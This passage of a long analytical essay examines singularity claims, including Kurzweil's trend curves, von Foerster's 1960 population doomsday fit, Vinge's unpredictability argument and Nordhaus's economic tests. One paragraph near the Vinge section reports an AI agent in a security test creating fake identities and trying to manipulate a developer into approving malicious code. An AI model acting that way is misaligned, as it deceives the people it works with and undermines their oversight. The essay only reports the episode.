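Kurzweil thinks the data fit doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so on his account nothing becomes infinite in 2045. His appendix also works through equations in which knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date, but he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite. He had already said in the 2001 essay that the singularity involves no mathematical discontinuity and that growth only looks vertical to people with unenhanced minds.

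Kurzweil's date of 2045 is the year in which his trend crosses a threshold he chose, a billionfold gain. Nothing special happens in the curve at that year, and a thousandfold threshold would give an earlier singularity from the same data.

The graph also measures only hardware. Kurzweil expected much of the software of intelligence to come from reverse engineering the brain, but the most capable systems have come from machine learning. Human-level AI in 2029 would therefore confirm his date but not all of his argument for it.

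### Milestones and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, had noticed the same acceleration in the mid-1990s and believed he was the first. He recalls keeping his distance from the singularity's followers because they sounded unscientific to him. In 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked him and four other members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's book. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis calls the book one of the most serious publications on the subject, but also a kind of "para-science" that lacks precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of uncertainty.

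One of his complaints concerns milestones. Besides the computers, Kurzweil plots major events in natural and human history, from the origin of life to the personal computer, and shows that the gaps between them shrink. The result depends on who picks the events. Modis had compiled a list of "canonical milestones" himself, and he notes that its dates are generally averages of clusters of events. Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists from different compilers, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They show much the same acceleration, so Kurzweil evidently didn't choose the events to suit his case. But all the compilers lived in the twentieth century and knew far more about recent events than remote ones, so the lists could share the bias that Schmidhuber suspected.

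Modis also objects that Kurzweil mistakes S-curves for exponentials. An S-curve, or logistic curve, rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. A population of fruit flies in a milk bottle grows this way. When the quantity reaches 1 per cent of its ceiling, it is only 1 per cent below the matching exponential, a difference too small for any historical data set to reveal. It reaches half the ceiling in fewer than seven more of its original doubling times, and by then its percentage growth rate has halved.

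Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. His law describes a series of these curves, each starting as the previous one flattens. This is a good reply for computing, where a new technology has taken over from the old one four times. But growth across the series is exponential only if each new technology arrives soon enough and has a high enough ceiling, and four successes are a small sample for predicting that the next one will.

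In 2002, Modis forecast that the rate of change was about to stop accelerating. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* returns to the question with twenty more years of data. If his milestones followed an exponential curve, three new ones of "cosmic" importance would have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he sees none. A logistic curve puts the next one in about 2033, and he suggests it could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

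This is a real test, because the two curves gave different dates in advance, but Modis also judges whether a milestone occurred. Someone who counted the deep learning systems of the 2010s as a milestone could decide the same test in Kurzweil's favor. In 2018, the social scientist Andrey Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to the milestones. The list that Modis and Kurzweil had used gave a singularity in 2029, and another compiled by the physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027. Korotayev expects change to slow down after that date rather than become infinitely fast. Researchers have thus fitted an exponential, a logistic curve and a hyperbola to similar lists of events, and these curves predict very different rates of change after the last event.

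### The population singularity of 2026

World population is a better test, because nobody has to choose the events. In 1960, *Science* published von Foerster's forecast in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a paper he wrote with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, his colleagues at the University of Illinois.

They began from the usual equation for a population N, in which it grows at a percentage rate a. Biologists generally assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and this gives the logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming nature, almost as if it were a single player in a game against it. They therefore let a rise with N:

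a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

When k is 1, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population, so doubling the population doubles the rate, and the population follows a hyperbola over time.

They then fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and obtained k = 0.99 and

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. In terms of the growth equation dA/dt = Aʳ, this corresponds to r of about 2.01. The typical deviation from the 24 estimates was about 7 per cent, which is remarkably small for two thousand years of poor records. The authors gave the date a margin of 5.5 years on either side. The exact day was a joke, as Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

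The following table sets the formula beside the mid-year counts in the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*.

| Year (middle) | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 0.93 |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.44 | 0.90 |
| 1993 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 1.00 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.16 | 1.14 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.85 | 3.6 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.22 | 16 |

For three decades the real population was ahead of the formula. James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby reported in the same journal in 1987 that world population was "still ahead of schedule". According to the historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the formula did better in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts. The real population fell behind the formula in about 1993,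 and on 13 November 2026 it was roughly 8.3 billion.

Sources disagree about when the fit failed because they date different events. The IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) gives 1993, when the total dropped below the curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) traces the start of the divergence to the 1960s.

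The growth rate shows why the earlier dates are more informative. On a hyperbola the rate has to keep rising, but in the World Bank's *Population Growth for World* it peaked at 2.12 per cent in 1963, three years after the paper appeared. By 1975, the year of Serrin's note, the population was growing slightly more slowly than the formula's required rate of about 1.9 per cent. The total stayed above the curve for another 18 years only because of the lead it had built up earlier. By 2020 the formula required growth of more than 15 per cent a year, and actual growth was below 1 per cent.

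Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The global birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level without any such mechanism, mostly through the choices of individual families. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance that population will peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) gives the expected peak as 10.3 billion, in the 2080s.

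"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" forecast an infinite population only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years, a condition stated in its subtitle. But it predicted with "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations. That prediction was right, and food did not run out. The paper's mistake was to assume that more people and better technology would keep producing faster population growth.

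### Later fits

Researchers continued to look for a singularity in long-run data after the slowdown. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population together with economic and financial indices and found a common critical date of 2052, give or take ten years, with oscillations that come faster as the date approaches. The infinity stands for a change of regime, which they thought had quite possibly already begun.

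Yakovenko shows that such data only loosely determine the date of a singularity. Johansen and Sornette had fitted curves to population data with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. The best exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close to the simple hyperbola's value of 1. Moving the date by twenty years therefore requires only a modest change in the curve's steepness.

His own fit uses data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He finds that a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030 fits only the years from 1700 to 2000, and that population followed a much slower growth curve before 1700. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, von Foerster's two thousand years of regular growth were two periods with different growth patterns, and it was a coincidence that one curve roughly fit both.

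Since population cannot become infinite, Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak, using a formula that physicists use for curves that approach each other without crossing. The new curve fits the past well, including the slowdown after 2000, and peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion people. The World Bank series he used stood at 8.215 billion in mid-2025 and was rising by about 75 million a year. At that pace it passed 8.23 billion within three months, so his peak was too low.

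*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) explains the hyperbola's failure differently, by deriving the hyperbola as an approximation to a more general equation. The approximation is good while population is small relative to a scale set by the equation, so it is least reliable near the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity. This is a good reason to distrust the date, but it doesn't explain the slowdown in growth, because with positive feedback the full equation reaches infinity even sooner than the hyperbola.

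In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the economist David Roodman fitted the hyperbolic equation to world output since 10,000 BC instead of to population. He added random shocks to the equation so that the fit gives a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047, and a measure of how surprising each period was. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the fit predicts. Roodman interprets the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast.

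| Fit | Data | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) | World population, about AD 1 to the 1950s | 2026.87, ± 5.5 years |
| Johansen and Sornette (2001) | Population, economic and financial indices | 2052, ± 10 years |
| Korotayev (2018) | Two lists of milestones | 2027 and 2029 |
| Roodman (2020) | World output since 10,000 BC | 2047 (median) |
| Yakovenko (2025) | World population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030, avoided by a peak |

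The dates lie within a few decades of one another, but their agreement is weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be, because population, output and the frequency of notable events all rose steeply in the same two centuries. Any hyperbola fitted to such data has to reach infinity soon after the steep part.

### Why the curve bent

The economist Michael Kremer explained the hyperbola rather than just fitting a curve to it. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) covers the period from one million BC to 1990 and derives the hyperbola from two causal links. First, each person has some chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Second, as Malthus argued, better technology feeds more people, and population grows until it consumes all the extra food. Together, these links make the population's growth rate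 proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1.

Kremer tested this without extrapolating a trend. When the ice sheets melted, about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated several populations. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived, and they had. Eurasia and Africa were ahead of the Americas, followed by Australia and then Tasmania, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The comparison covers only five regions, which also differed in crops and animals. But this evidence is separate from the population totals that the model was meant to explain.

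Korotayev and his colleagues built on the same idea. If technology rises with population, output per person does too, so total output rises with the square of population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* finds this steeper, "quadratic" hyperbola in world output between AD 1 and 1973.

The two links also show where population growth could depart from the hyperbola. The second link holds only if people use extra income to raise more surviving children. Once richer families choose to have fewer, technology can continue to improve while population growth slows. Kremer included this change in his model. A demographer thinking in these terms in 1960 would have known to check whether birth rates fell as countries grew richer. In industrial countries, they had been falling for generations. Someone comparing only total population with the fitted curve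 would have seen nothing wrong until 1993.

The same model does not determine what happens to output. A slower-growing population supplies fewer new inventors, so hyperbolic growth in output would need another source of invention. Data on past populations cannot show whether machines could fill that role, because the answer depends on how research works. Nordhaus therefore tested economic data for specific signs that machines were beginning to fill it.

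Kurzweil's law has more support than a trend line alone, since engineers do use computers to design computers, and better computers do attract investment. Its weakest assumption is that a new technology will take over when the current one reaches its limits. Even if the doubling times on his graph are regular, they do not show whether the next technology will be ready when chips stop improving.

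## A future that cannot be predicted

Kurzweil extended his curves to predict the dates of events decades ahead. Vinge thought such forecasts would stop working once minds greater than human ones began to act in the world, so he saw the singularity as a limit to foresight.

### Vinge's claim

Vinge first encountered the problem while writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in 1966, but he never wrote the sequel he considered important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, quotes his account of trying to write a similar story. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

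In his 1983 *Omni* column, which SF Dictionary quotes, Vinge extended the point to science fiction as a whole. He thought that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
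2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, and he expected success within thirty years mainly because hardware was improving steadily.

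Vinge based his argument that prediction would then fail on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He expected superhuman minds to run such simulations much faster still and to create even more intelligent minds, so that developments once expected in a million years might come within a century. Yudkowsky, in his post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained that this matters for forecasting because human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. Every existing model of progress therefore describes a world in which people were the most intelligent actors.

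Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which would probably never reach a human insight even if it ran at high speed for a thousand years of its own time. A fast human-like mind might act before people could predict what it would do, but they could understand its actions afterwards. Only strong superhumanity would make the future incomprehensible, and Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like.

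### Three readings

"Unpredictable" can mean at least three things here:

- **The strong reading:** nobody can predict anything about the world after superhuman minds arrive.
- **The chess reading:** nobody can predict the particular actions of such minds, but people can predict some of the outcomes.
- **The weak reading:** prediction is still possible, but harder than it used to be.

The usual argument for the strong reading concerns Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play that move and be just as strong, so a weaker player can't always predict it. That is correct, but it applies only to the moves. An amateur facing a champion can't predict the champion's moves but can still predict losing. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as a program becomes stronger, people become less sure of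 its next move and surer that it will win.

Arbital makes the point more precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you, not knowing which it will choose, give each a 5 per cent chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your percentages. On every turn, you have the same expectations about either opponent's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests a strength you had missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You can forecast the result because you know that Deep Blue chooses moves that help it win, even if you can't calculate what those moves will be.

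This is easy in chess because the programmers chose the goal. Someone predicting what a superhuman mind would do in the world might not know its goal. But according to Arbital, many different goals require the same means, an idea called instrumental convergence. A person who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it moved electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, we could expect a superhuman agent to acquire energy whatever its purpose.

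Forecasts like this are possible but very broad, and they don't show whether people would survive. They are also less useful if several superhuman agents want different things. A spectator watching two equally strong chess programs can't predict the moves or the winner.

Vinge compared people facing a superhuman mind to goldfish, dogs and flatworms. These comparisons favour the strong reading but are weak evidence for it. A goldfish has no theory of minds, whereas Deep Blue's programmers understood how it chose its moves even though they could not match its play. The programmer Hal Finney (1998) also pointed out, in a mailing-list discussion of Vinge's idea, that even ants can predict some aspects of human behaviour.

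### Which reading Vinge held

At different times, Vinge made every version of the claim, from the weakest to the strongest. Hanson tried to settle the matter in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment, received 13 replies and then opened a two-week debate (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson 1998). During the debate, Vinge reduced his point to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress and that it would produce progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson concluded that Vinge still liked the word "unknowable" but did not mean it literally.

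This is close to the weak reading. Vinge added that he enjoyed speculating about the world after the singularity and thought some scenarios were more likely than others. Hanson then gave up on the focused debate he had wanted, saying he had wrongly assumed that Vinge had a specific enough concept in mind.

Later statements were even stronger. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said that events after the singularity were as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm, which made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. But in the same talk he predicted that AIs would be wise enough to keep humanity as a backup.

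The strong reading rules out that prediction and many others made by people who hold it. If nothing about the world after the first superhuman mind is predictable, nobody can say that progress will keep accelerating, that machines will go on designing better machines, or that the human era will end. The strong reading still allows forecasts of when that mind will arrive, since they concern the period before it, but it rules out most forecasts of an intelligence explosion, since most of the explosion would come afterwards.

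The strong reading also removes any reason to prepare. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people were free to set the initial conditions and could make the result less harmful. This is true only if some initial conditions predictably lead to better results than others. Someone who accepts the strong reading could prefer a careful project to a reckless one only for its effects before the singularity.

Stewart Brand, in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, described a related danger. People who treat everything beyond a few decades as unknowable may come to see haste as a virtue. Vinge's practical advice was more sensible than his flatworm comparison. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) recommended working out several credible scenarios and watching for symptoms of each, while admitting that they would not cover every surprise. Such planning would be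 pointless if the strong reading were true.

### The comparison with a black hole

In 1983 Vinge drew his comparison with the centre of a black hole, but the usual name for his view is now "event horizon", which is a different place. The encyclopedia article *Gravitational singularity* explains that no outside observer can ever see the singularity behind the horizon. General relativity still works well, however, at the horizon of a large black hole.

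A horizon therefore blocks observation but not prediction. Physicists can calculate the path of a probe after it crosses the horizon, although they will never receive a signal from it. Forecasters can never observe future events, but Vinge claims that a singularity would also make their calculations fail. Some critics think that "singularity" is neither literally accurate nor a useful metaphor, but Vinge's original comparison with the centre, where the theory itself fails, fits his claim better than the horizon does.

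Crossing a horizon is irreversible, and that feature might carry over. So might the fact that a traveller falling into a large black hole would notice nothing special at the boundary. The roboticist Hans Moravec raised a similar point when Vinge used the word "singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge recalled that Moravec agreed with everything except the term. Moravec expected the transition to be smooth for those taking part and said he intended to "ride that curve". Vinge conceded that his claim might not matter if people became more intelligent along the way. *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, likewise notes that to someone falling in, the horizon always seems to be further down.

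The limit of human foresight varies with the subject and with what forecasters know, unlike a black hole's horizon, which is a sharp boundary in a definite place. Someone forecasting a year before the first superhuman mind would know much that Vinge could not have known in 1993. How much this helps depends on the speed of the transition, because people can keep revising their forecasts if it takes years but not if it takes about a hundred hours.

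In the interview, Vinge said that most of his friends considered the fast version very unlikely, but he found it imaginable. His example was the Slammer worm, a malicious program that, as he remembered it, reached nearly all its accessible targets worldwide in about 20 minutes. The worm shows how quickly software can spread, but because it only copied itself, it is little evidence of how quickly a machine could invent something.

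### What would count as evidence

Evidence about whether superhuman minds will arrive is easier to find than evidence about whether they would be unpredictable. Vinge had given a range of dates for their arrival, and in his 2007 talk he described what people would see if the singularity failed to come. Large software projects would fail more and more spectacularly, demand for better hardware would fall, and Moore's law would stop even without a physical barrier. These signs could count against his forecast before those dates passed, but they would not show whether a superhuman mind would be predictable if it did arrive.

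Decisive evidence about the strong reading would come only after the singularity, which is too late. Forecasts of that world would support the reading if they did no better than chance and refute it if they did clearly better. Until then, one can test only the argument behind it, that predicting anything about a superior mind requires equal intelligence, and chess programs are already a counterexample to that.

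Researchers can test the chess reading now by asking people to forecast both the actions and the results of systems that outperform them. The reading holds up well in chess, but cases where people don't know an agent's goal are harder. An August 2026 Axios article, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, reports that an Anthropic agent in an unusually permissive security test created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code. Anyone forecasting the outcome would have needed to know what the agent would try to achieve and which methods it would accept. The episode is not evidence of an incomprehensible mind, though, because fraud is a familiar human method.

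On the weak reading, forecasts over a fixed period, such as five years, should become less accurate as machines become more capable. Vinge offered only an impression as evidence. When he began writing, his ideas seemed to take decades to enter the wider culture, but by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Even a measured decline in accuracy would be ambiguous, because rapid change produced entirely by people could have the same effect. Supporting Vinge's explanation would require showing that forecasts fail most often where machines are making the discoveries.

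### "The takeoff has started"

In June 2025, Sam Altman opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Four months earlier, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all* (2026), Elon Musk had described humanity as "on the event horizon of the singularity". Both use the term differently from Vinge. Fortune (2025) interpreted Altman's event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Klainerman, a mathematician, interprets the event horizon as a point of no return, reached when a system can improve itself autonomously.

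In his next sentence, Altman wrote that humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence". By his own account, the superhuman mind that Vinge's claim requires did not yet exist. Altman also went on to make predictions, including that the scientific insights behind existing systems "will take us very far", so he was not saying that the future had become unpredictable.

"Takeoff" is just as loose. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors, from a soft one, which takes years. Altman can only have meant a soft takeoff, since more than a year later Axios reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Vinge noted that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff begins and ends, so the claim that one "has started" is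 very hard to refute unless the speaker names a quantity, such as the share of AI research that machines complete without help, and a threshold for it.

"Past the event horizon" implies that nobody can turn back. It could mean that competition makes stopping impossible, as Vinge argued in 1993. He thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that any country banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. This claim can be checked against how governments and companies behave. The phrase can't mean that AI would keep improving itself without people while people still run the process. Klainerman doubts that AI has crossed any such threshold, because improving parts of a system under human direction is very different from a process that sustains itself.

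In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Both were predicting how the arrival of superintelligence would turn out, which nobody could do if the strong reading were true.

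## An economic singularity

An economic singularity is a lasting acceleration in the growth of output to rates far outside the historical range. Claims about output can be tested against published statistics, unlike claims about whether a superhuman mind would be predictable. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) sets the threshold at 20 per cent a year, which would double output every 3.8 years. US growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, according to Jones in *AI and Our Economic Future*. At that rate, output doubles every 35 years.

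### How machines could speed up growth

An economy produces its output with labour and capital (machines, buildings and software). People consume part of the output and invest the rest in more capital. Today, investment can add machines but not workers, so each new machine adds less output than the last. For example, a workshop with ten workers and ten machines gains little from an eleventh machine, because nobody is free to run it.

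If machines could do the workers' jobs as well, the brake would disappear:

1. Output becomes proportional to capital, Y = AK, where A is the output from one unit of capital.
2. People invest a fraction s of output, so capital grows at the rate sA (ignoring wear).
3. If A stays constant, growth is exponential. With s at 20 per cent and A at 0.25, capital and output grow by 5 per cent a year.
4. If better technology raises A, the growth rate rises too. When A reaches 0.5, capital grows by 10 per cent a year.
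5. If a larger economy also improves technology faster, the growth rate feeds on itself and can reach infinity at a finite date.

Replacing labour is therefore not enough to make growth accelerate. Steps 1 to 3 give steady growth, which might be fast, but acceleration requires step 4 or 5.

### The elasticity of substitution

When capital can replace labour only partly, economists measure how easily it does so by the elasticity of substitution between the two. This is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital. If the elasticity is 1.25 and labour becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to capital, firms use about 12.5 per cent more capital per worker. As capital becomes more plentiful, its share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

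Suppose that the number of workers never changes, that capital and output both start at 1, and that capital and labour each begin with half of all income. The standard formula, with e for the elasticity and L for labour, is

Y = [½K^((e−1)/e) + ½L^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1))

At e = 1 it becomes the square root of K × L. Multiplying capital by a hundred, and then by a hundred again, gives:

| Capital | Output if e = 0.5 | Output if e = 1 | Output if e = 2 |
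|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Capital's final share of income | 0.01% | 50% | 99% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output never exceeds 2, however many machines the economy has. With an elasticity of 2, a unit of capital always produces at least 0.25 units of output, so investment can sustain growth without more workers. An elasticity of 1 is the borderline case, in which output keeps rising but each unit of capital produces less and less.

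Nordhaus applies this to "information capital", such as computers and software. In his simulation, the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth changes little for decades, but after about 70 years it exceeds the range of his chart. Wages are growing by 200 per cent a year in year 80, even though nearly all income by then goes to the owners of capital, because total income grows faster than the workers' share of it shrinks.

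Output in this model is finite at every date. *Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks*, a 2024 paper on how industries supply one another, calls the result extreme exponential growth rather than a mathematical singularity. The paper is right that output never becomes infinite, but the growth is faster than exponential. Nordhaus assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, so his model stops at step 4. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) includes a version of step 5, in which production generates data that firms use to automate more tasks. Output then reaches infinity at a finite date, provided that the savings rate never falls towards zero.

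### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus asked what an economy approaching such a singularity would look like, and compared the answer with US data. One of his seven tests, on demand, is whether consumers shift their spending towards the goods whose prices fall fastest. If they do, the fastest-improving industries come to make up most of the economy and raise its average growth. The other six tests concern production.

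| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods that become cheaper | In up to 90 categories of consumption, 1929 to 2013, spending shifted slightly towards goods that became dearer | Not met |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Output per unit of all inputs grew by 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Not met |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Met |
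| Capital goods become cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Prices fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Not met |
| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell in all three periods | Not met |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Met |
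| Wage growth accelerates | Real pay in private business grew by 2.3%, then 2.6%, then 1.5% a year | Not met |

He extended the trends for the two tests that the data met. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. At the pace since 2000, the US would reach that point in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate. He concluded that the singularity "is not near", but called this conclusion tentative and invited others to repeat the tests.

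The dates are the weakest part of Nordhaus's analysis, because he extends straight lines to date a process that is supposed to accelerate. In his model, when capital's share is 40 per cent, it rises by only half a point to one point a year, and the simulated break is well under a century away. The observed rise of nearly half a point a year is close to that, but output in the model would already be growing by at least 4 per cent a year at that stage, far faster than the US economy was growing. Capital's share has probably been rising for some other reason, and Nordhaus mentions housing and measurement errors.

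Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* pointed out that four of the six production tests went the wrong way. His title suggests a different conclusion from Nordhaus's, which is that the model may describe the economy poorly. If so, it can't show that a singularity is a century away either.

For the journal version, Nordhaus (2021) added a direct test of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. This elasticity matters most to the argument, but the data are least informative about it because the estimates cluster around 1 and can't reliably rule out values on either side. It could also change, since past estimates come from a time when machines could do only some of what workers do.

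Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had objected that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77 per cent of information technology in 2002, and that any hidden gains there would appear in what those businesses sold. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to only about 2.5 per cent of GDP. He calculated that even understating productivity growth in these products by 10 points a year would understate total growth by just 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points (10 per cent of 2.5 per cent). An error of that size would matter in a debate about stagnation, but it could not hide a rise towards 20 per cent growth.

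### The tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats Nordhaus's 2021 exercise every month, using three of his six indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It drops the elasticity and unrecorded productivity growth because both are hard to measure regularly. It also drops the ratio of capital to output because a singularity could push it either way. The ratio could rise if companies build up capital before automation pays off, but it would eventually fall as each unit of capital produces more.

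The July 2026 edition rates twelve indicators:

- **Strong evidence (2):** capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business capital.
- **Mild evidence (4):** real interest rates, electricity generation, information equipment's share of all equipment, and software's share of software and research.
- **Neutral (6):** growth in output, in labour productivity, in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs) and in energy use, and two measures of how much spending ends up with capital along entire supply chains.

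The Lab sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. Its ratings compare recent values with the range it would expect if each indicator had stayed at its 2010 level, so a long-running trend can be rated strong just because it continued. Both indicators rated strong are long-running trends. Growth in output and productivity, which a singularity would have to raise, shows no break from the past.

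Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Lab, is more optimistic about the latest figures. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 per cent average of the previous decade. AI can explain only part of that increase. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from *The Economist*, puts the share of working hours that involve generative AI at 4.1 per cent in late 2024 and 5.7 per cent in mid-2025. If AI made work 50 per cent more productive in that additional 1.6 per cent of hours, output would rise by 0.8 per cent.

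One good year is weak evidence of a lasting change, but governments already rely on forecasts that assume one. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Congressional Budget Office added a productivity gain from AI to its baseline in February 2026. If higher productivity growth proves temporary, federal borrowing could be about 2.2 trillion dollars higher over ten years. Even growth of 2.7 per cent is much closer to normal than to Nordhaus's threshold.

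### The tasks that machines can't do

Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries without causing explosive growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) treat AI as a continuation of this process. Their explanation for the lack of explosive growth builds on the economist William Baumol's "cost disease". As machines make some things cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever still needs labour. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

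Suppose a product requires 100 essential tasks and 100 workers do one each. Machines then take over 90 tasks at almost no cost. All 100 workers move to the remaining ten, and output rises tenfold but no further. If machines take over 99 tasks, output can rise a hundredfold, but the number of workers still limits it until machines take over the last task.

In this example, output grows by about 2 per cent a year if machines take over 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, so continual automation is compatible with steady growth. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". He observes that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive.

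Aghion and colleagues nevertheless find several ways for their model to produce a singularity. If machines take over every task in production and technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit, though output stays finite at every date. A finite-time singularity requires feedback through research. In a simple case of their model, where technology A makes workers more productive, new ideas arrive at the rate

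dA/dt = K^β × A^φ

The equation leaves out the number of human researchers, which stays constant. Here β measures how much of the research can be done by capital, and φ measures how far existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. In the long run, capital grows in step with A, so the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(β+φ), apart from a constant. This is the standard growth equation with r = β + φ, and growth is singular if the sum exceeds 1.

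If machines do all the research, β is 1, and any positive φ is enough for a singularity. If β is 0.5, φ has to exceed 0.5. A singularity therefore doesn't require complete automation, provided that machines can compensate for scarce researchers and earlier discoveries help enough with later ones. If ideas become harder to find, φ may be negative, in which case even fully automated research does not produce a singularity.

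Weak links are a good argument against infinite growth, but a less convincing one against a break in history. If machines took over 99 of the 100 tasks in twenty years, output would grow by an average of 26 per cent a year over that period, which is above Nordhaus's threshold. The last task would still limit output. Whether there is a break therefore depends largely on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, which a bottleneck doesn't determine.

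### Growth in steps

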